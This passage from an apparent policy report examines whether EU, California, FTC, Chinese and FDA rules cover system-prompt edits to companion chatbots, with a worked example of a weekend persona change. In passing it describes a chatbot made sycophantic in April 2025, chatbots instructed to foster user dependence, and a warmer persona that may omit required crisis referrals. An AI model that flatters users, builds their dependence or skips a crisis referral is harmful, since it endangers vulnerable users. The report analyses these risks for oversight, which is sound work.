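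The same risk duties will apply to ChatGPT by January 2027, because it was designated a very large online search engine on August 31, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must also assess. The assessment must cover users' mental well-being, so a repeat of the April 2025 flattery would be relevant.

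The designation may also help outsiders study prompt changes, because vetted researchers can request data from very large services to investigate systemic risks. They might ask OpenAI for dated prompts and test results, though OpenAI could object that these are trade secrets. Most companion apps are too small for these rules to apply.

### California's definitions of a modified model and a companion

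The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a report, so a company such as OpenAI could include prompt edits in its criteria or leave them out.

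The law defines a frontier model by its training, which editing a prompt doesn't change. A lawyer could still argue that the law already covers prompts, because it defines an AI model broadly as a "machine-based system" that generates outputs from inputs. Even so, the required risk assessments concern only catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Deleting an instruction against helping with biological weapons might matter under that standard, but making a chatbot more flattering wouldn't, even if it harmed many people one at a time.

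Another California law, summarised in the Legislature's digest of SB 53, covers substantial modifications to a generative AI "system or service". This wording seems more likely to include a prompt. However, the developer then has to publish documentation of its training data, and users would learn nothing about the edit from that.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations. A persona edit could therefore bring a product under the law. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, but a shop's bot may no longer qualify if the shop instructs it to remember customers' troubles and ask about them next time.

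Operators of companion chatbots must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Editing the prompt doesn't trigger a new assessment, but an operator that accidentally weakens its protocol this way could be sued.

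From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The number might fall if a new prompt made a chatbot miss signs of distress, but a yearly total can't show which edit caused the fall, or whether fewer users were in distress. In September 2026 California's governor signed more laws to protect children, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Whatever the prompt, such limits reduce what a company can gain from a persona that keeps children talking.

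### The FTC's orders and China's draft rules

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after release. Full answers would reveal much of what is missing from the public record about how these companies select personas.

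The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies that received orders had to describe their practices, but they had no continuing duty to report prompt edits. Neither Slingshot nor Chai received an order. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. If it learned that a company had promised its chatbot discouraged dependence and then instructed the chatbot to encourage it, the edit could be evidence of deception.

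China's internet regulator proposed more direct controls in its draft rules on human-like AI interaction, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal. This is unusual because it covers a company's aims as well as what the chatbot says. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

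The draft required a security assessment when a provider launched or added human-like functions, when new technology caused major changes to the service, or when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Adding a character through a prompt might count as adding a function, but a change of tone probably wouldn't. The final rules may differ from the draft, as Chinese regulators loosened their 2023 rules on generative AI considerably before finalizing them. Even a small change to these triggers could decide whether a persona edit needs an assessment.

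### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical software before they are written. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

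A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which should be few and specific. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them. The third assesses their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact. For example, a plan for software that detects irregular heartbeats might allow retraining on data from new models of watch, provided the software still detects at least 95% of cases in a fixed test.

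Ash most likely doesn't fall under this system. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, but generally not low-risk wellness products. Slingshot has presented Ash as a wellness product, and there seems to be no public record of the FDA authorising it. A change control plan is part of an application to sell a medical device, so a product that isn't a medical device can't have one. Ash's regulatory status would change if Slingshot advertised it as a treatment for depression.

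Ash's loop would partly fit a plan. Slingshot could list changes to tone, pacing and length as permitted, and exclude changes to the crisis instructions. Its existing reviews and tests could serve as the protocol. But the FDA would presumably want evidence that Ash still relieved symptoms, and next-day retention doesn't show that. A plan should also specify its changes in advance, and the candidate changes may be too varied for that, because Slingshot's agents decide what to try only after reading recent conversations.

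A change can also stay within its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program that rates patients' risk before surgery, and another program uses those ratings to set its alarms. A planned update makes the first program more accurate but shifts its ratings, so the second may work worse even though nobody changed it. A new chatbot persona could similarly affect a separate crisis detector if the detector's makers had tuned it on conversations with the old persona.

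### A Friday edit to a companion bot

Suppose a small US company runs a companion bot on a model rented from a large developer. The bot has users in California and the EU and holds 200,000 conversations a day. Retention has dipped, so at 5 p.m. on a Friday a product manager adds "Be warmer and ask a follow-up question" to the system prompt. By 9 a.m. on Monday, the bot will have held more than half a million conversations using the new prompt.

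| Rule | Does the edit trigger a duty? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | The high-risk rules apply, and the bot has a listed purpose or is a medical device |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | The company retrains the model with over a third of the original compute |
| Digital Services Act | No | The bot is part of a very large platform, and the edit counts as a critical functionality |
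| SB 53 | No | The company develops frontier models and its own criteria include such edits |
| SB 243 | No new duty, but the existing ones continue | The edit weakens the crisis protocol |
| FTC orders | No | The FTC orders this company to describe its practices |
| China's draft rules | Probably not, even if the company served China | The edit adds a human-like function |
| FDA rules | No | The company sells the bot as a treatment |

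SB 243 is therefore the law most likely to matter that weekend. Suppose a user writes on Saturday night that they don't want to be alive. If a separate program detects this and displays a crisis hotline, the edit probably makes no difference. But if the referral depends on another sentence in the same prompt, the bot may follow the new instruction instead, sympathising and asking what happened that day without giving the referral that the protocol requires.

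The company could have found this problem on Friday by running a few hundred test messages about suicide with the old and new prompts. SB 243 doesn't require this test, but the company has a reason to run it because it could face lawsuits under the law. The more likely harm is that some users become a little more dependent on the bot, which probably wouldn't break any of these rules.

### Review and urgent fixes

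A law that required approval for every prompt edit would delay urgent fixes. In April 2025, OpenAI's emergency prompt edit reached ChatGPT's users before the rollback of a flattering model did. If both fixes had needed a regulator's approval, people would have had that model for longer. CERRE similarly argues that a very broad definition of "substantial modification" under the AI Act would discourage companies from improving their systems.

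This is a strong argument against requiring approval before every edit, but it doesn't justify having no review. Most of the edits in these cases weren't urgent. Slingshot could have waited a week to give Ash a more distinctive writing voice, and the company in the example was only trying to raise retention, so it could have waited too. A law could let companies make emergency edits immediately and require a report afterwards. SB 53 already requires reports of serious incidents, within 15 days for most and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

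Companies would then have an incentive to call every edit an emergency. A regulator could limit this by accepting the label only for edits that respond to a documented harm and requiring the company to test the new text within a few days or remove it. Restoring an earlier prompt could be exempt from prior approval, because the company already knows how the chatbot behaves with it.

Plans approved in advance would also reduce delays for routine edits. They work best when a regulator can state a clear limit, such as a maximum rate of sycophantic replies. A plan that allowed any "improvement to tone" would be too vague to prevent much. Small companies might struggle to write a plan and run the tests, so a law could reasonably start with chatbots that have many users or that people rely on for their mental health.

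Reviewing edits one at a time can miss a gradual change. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra work for companies. Such a check could be worthwhile in a case like Ash, where the corrected gains were small in every cycle but added up to about 13%. A regulator that looked only at edits with a true effect above 5% would probably have reviewed none of Ash's edits.
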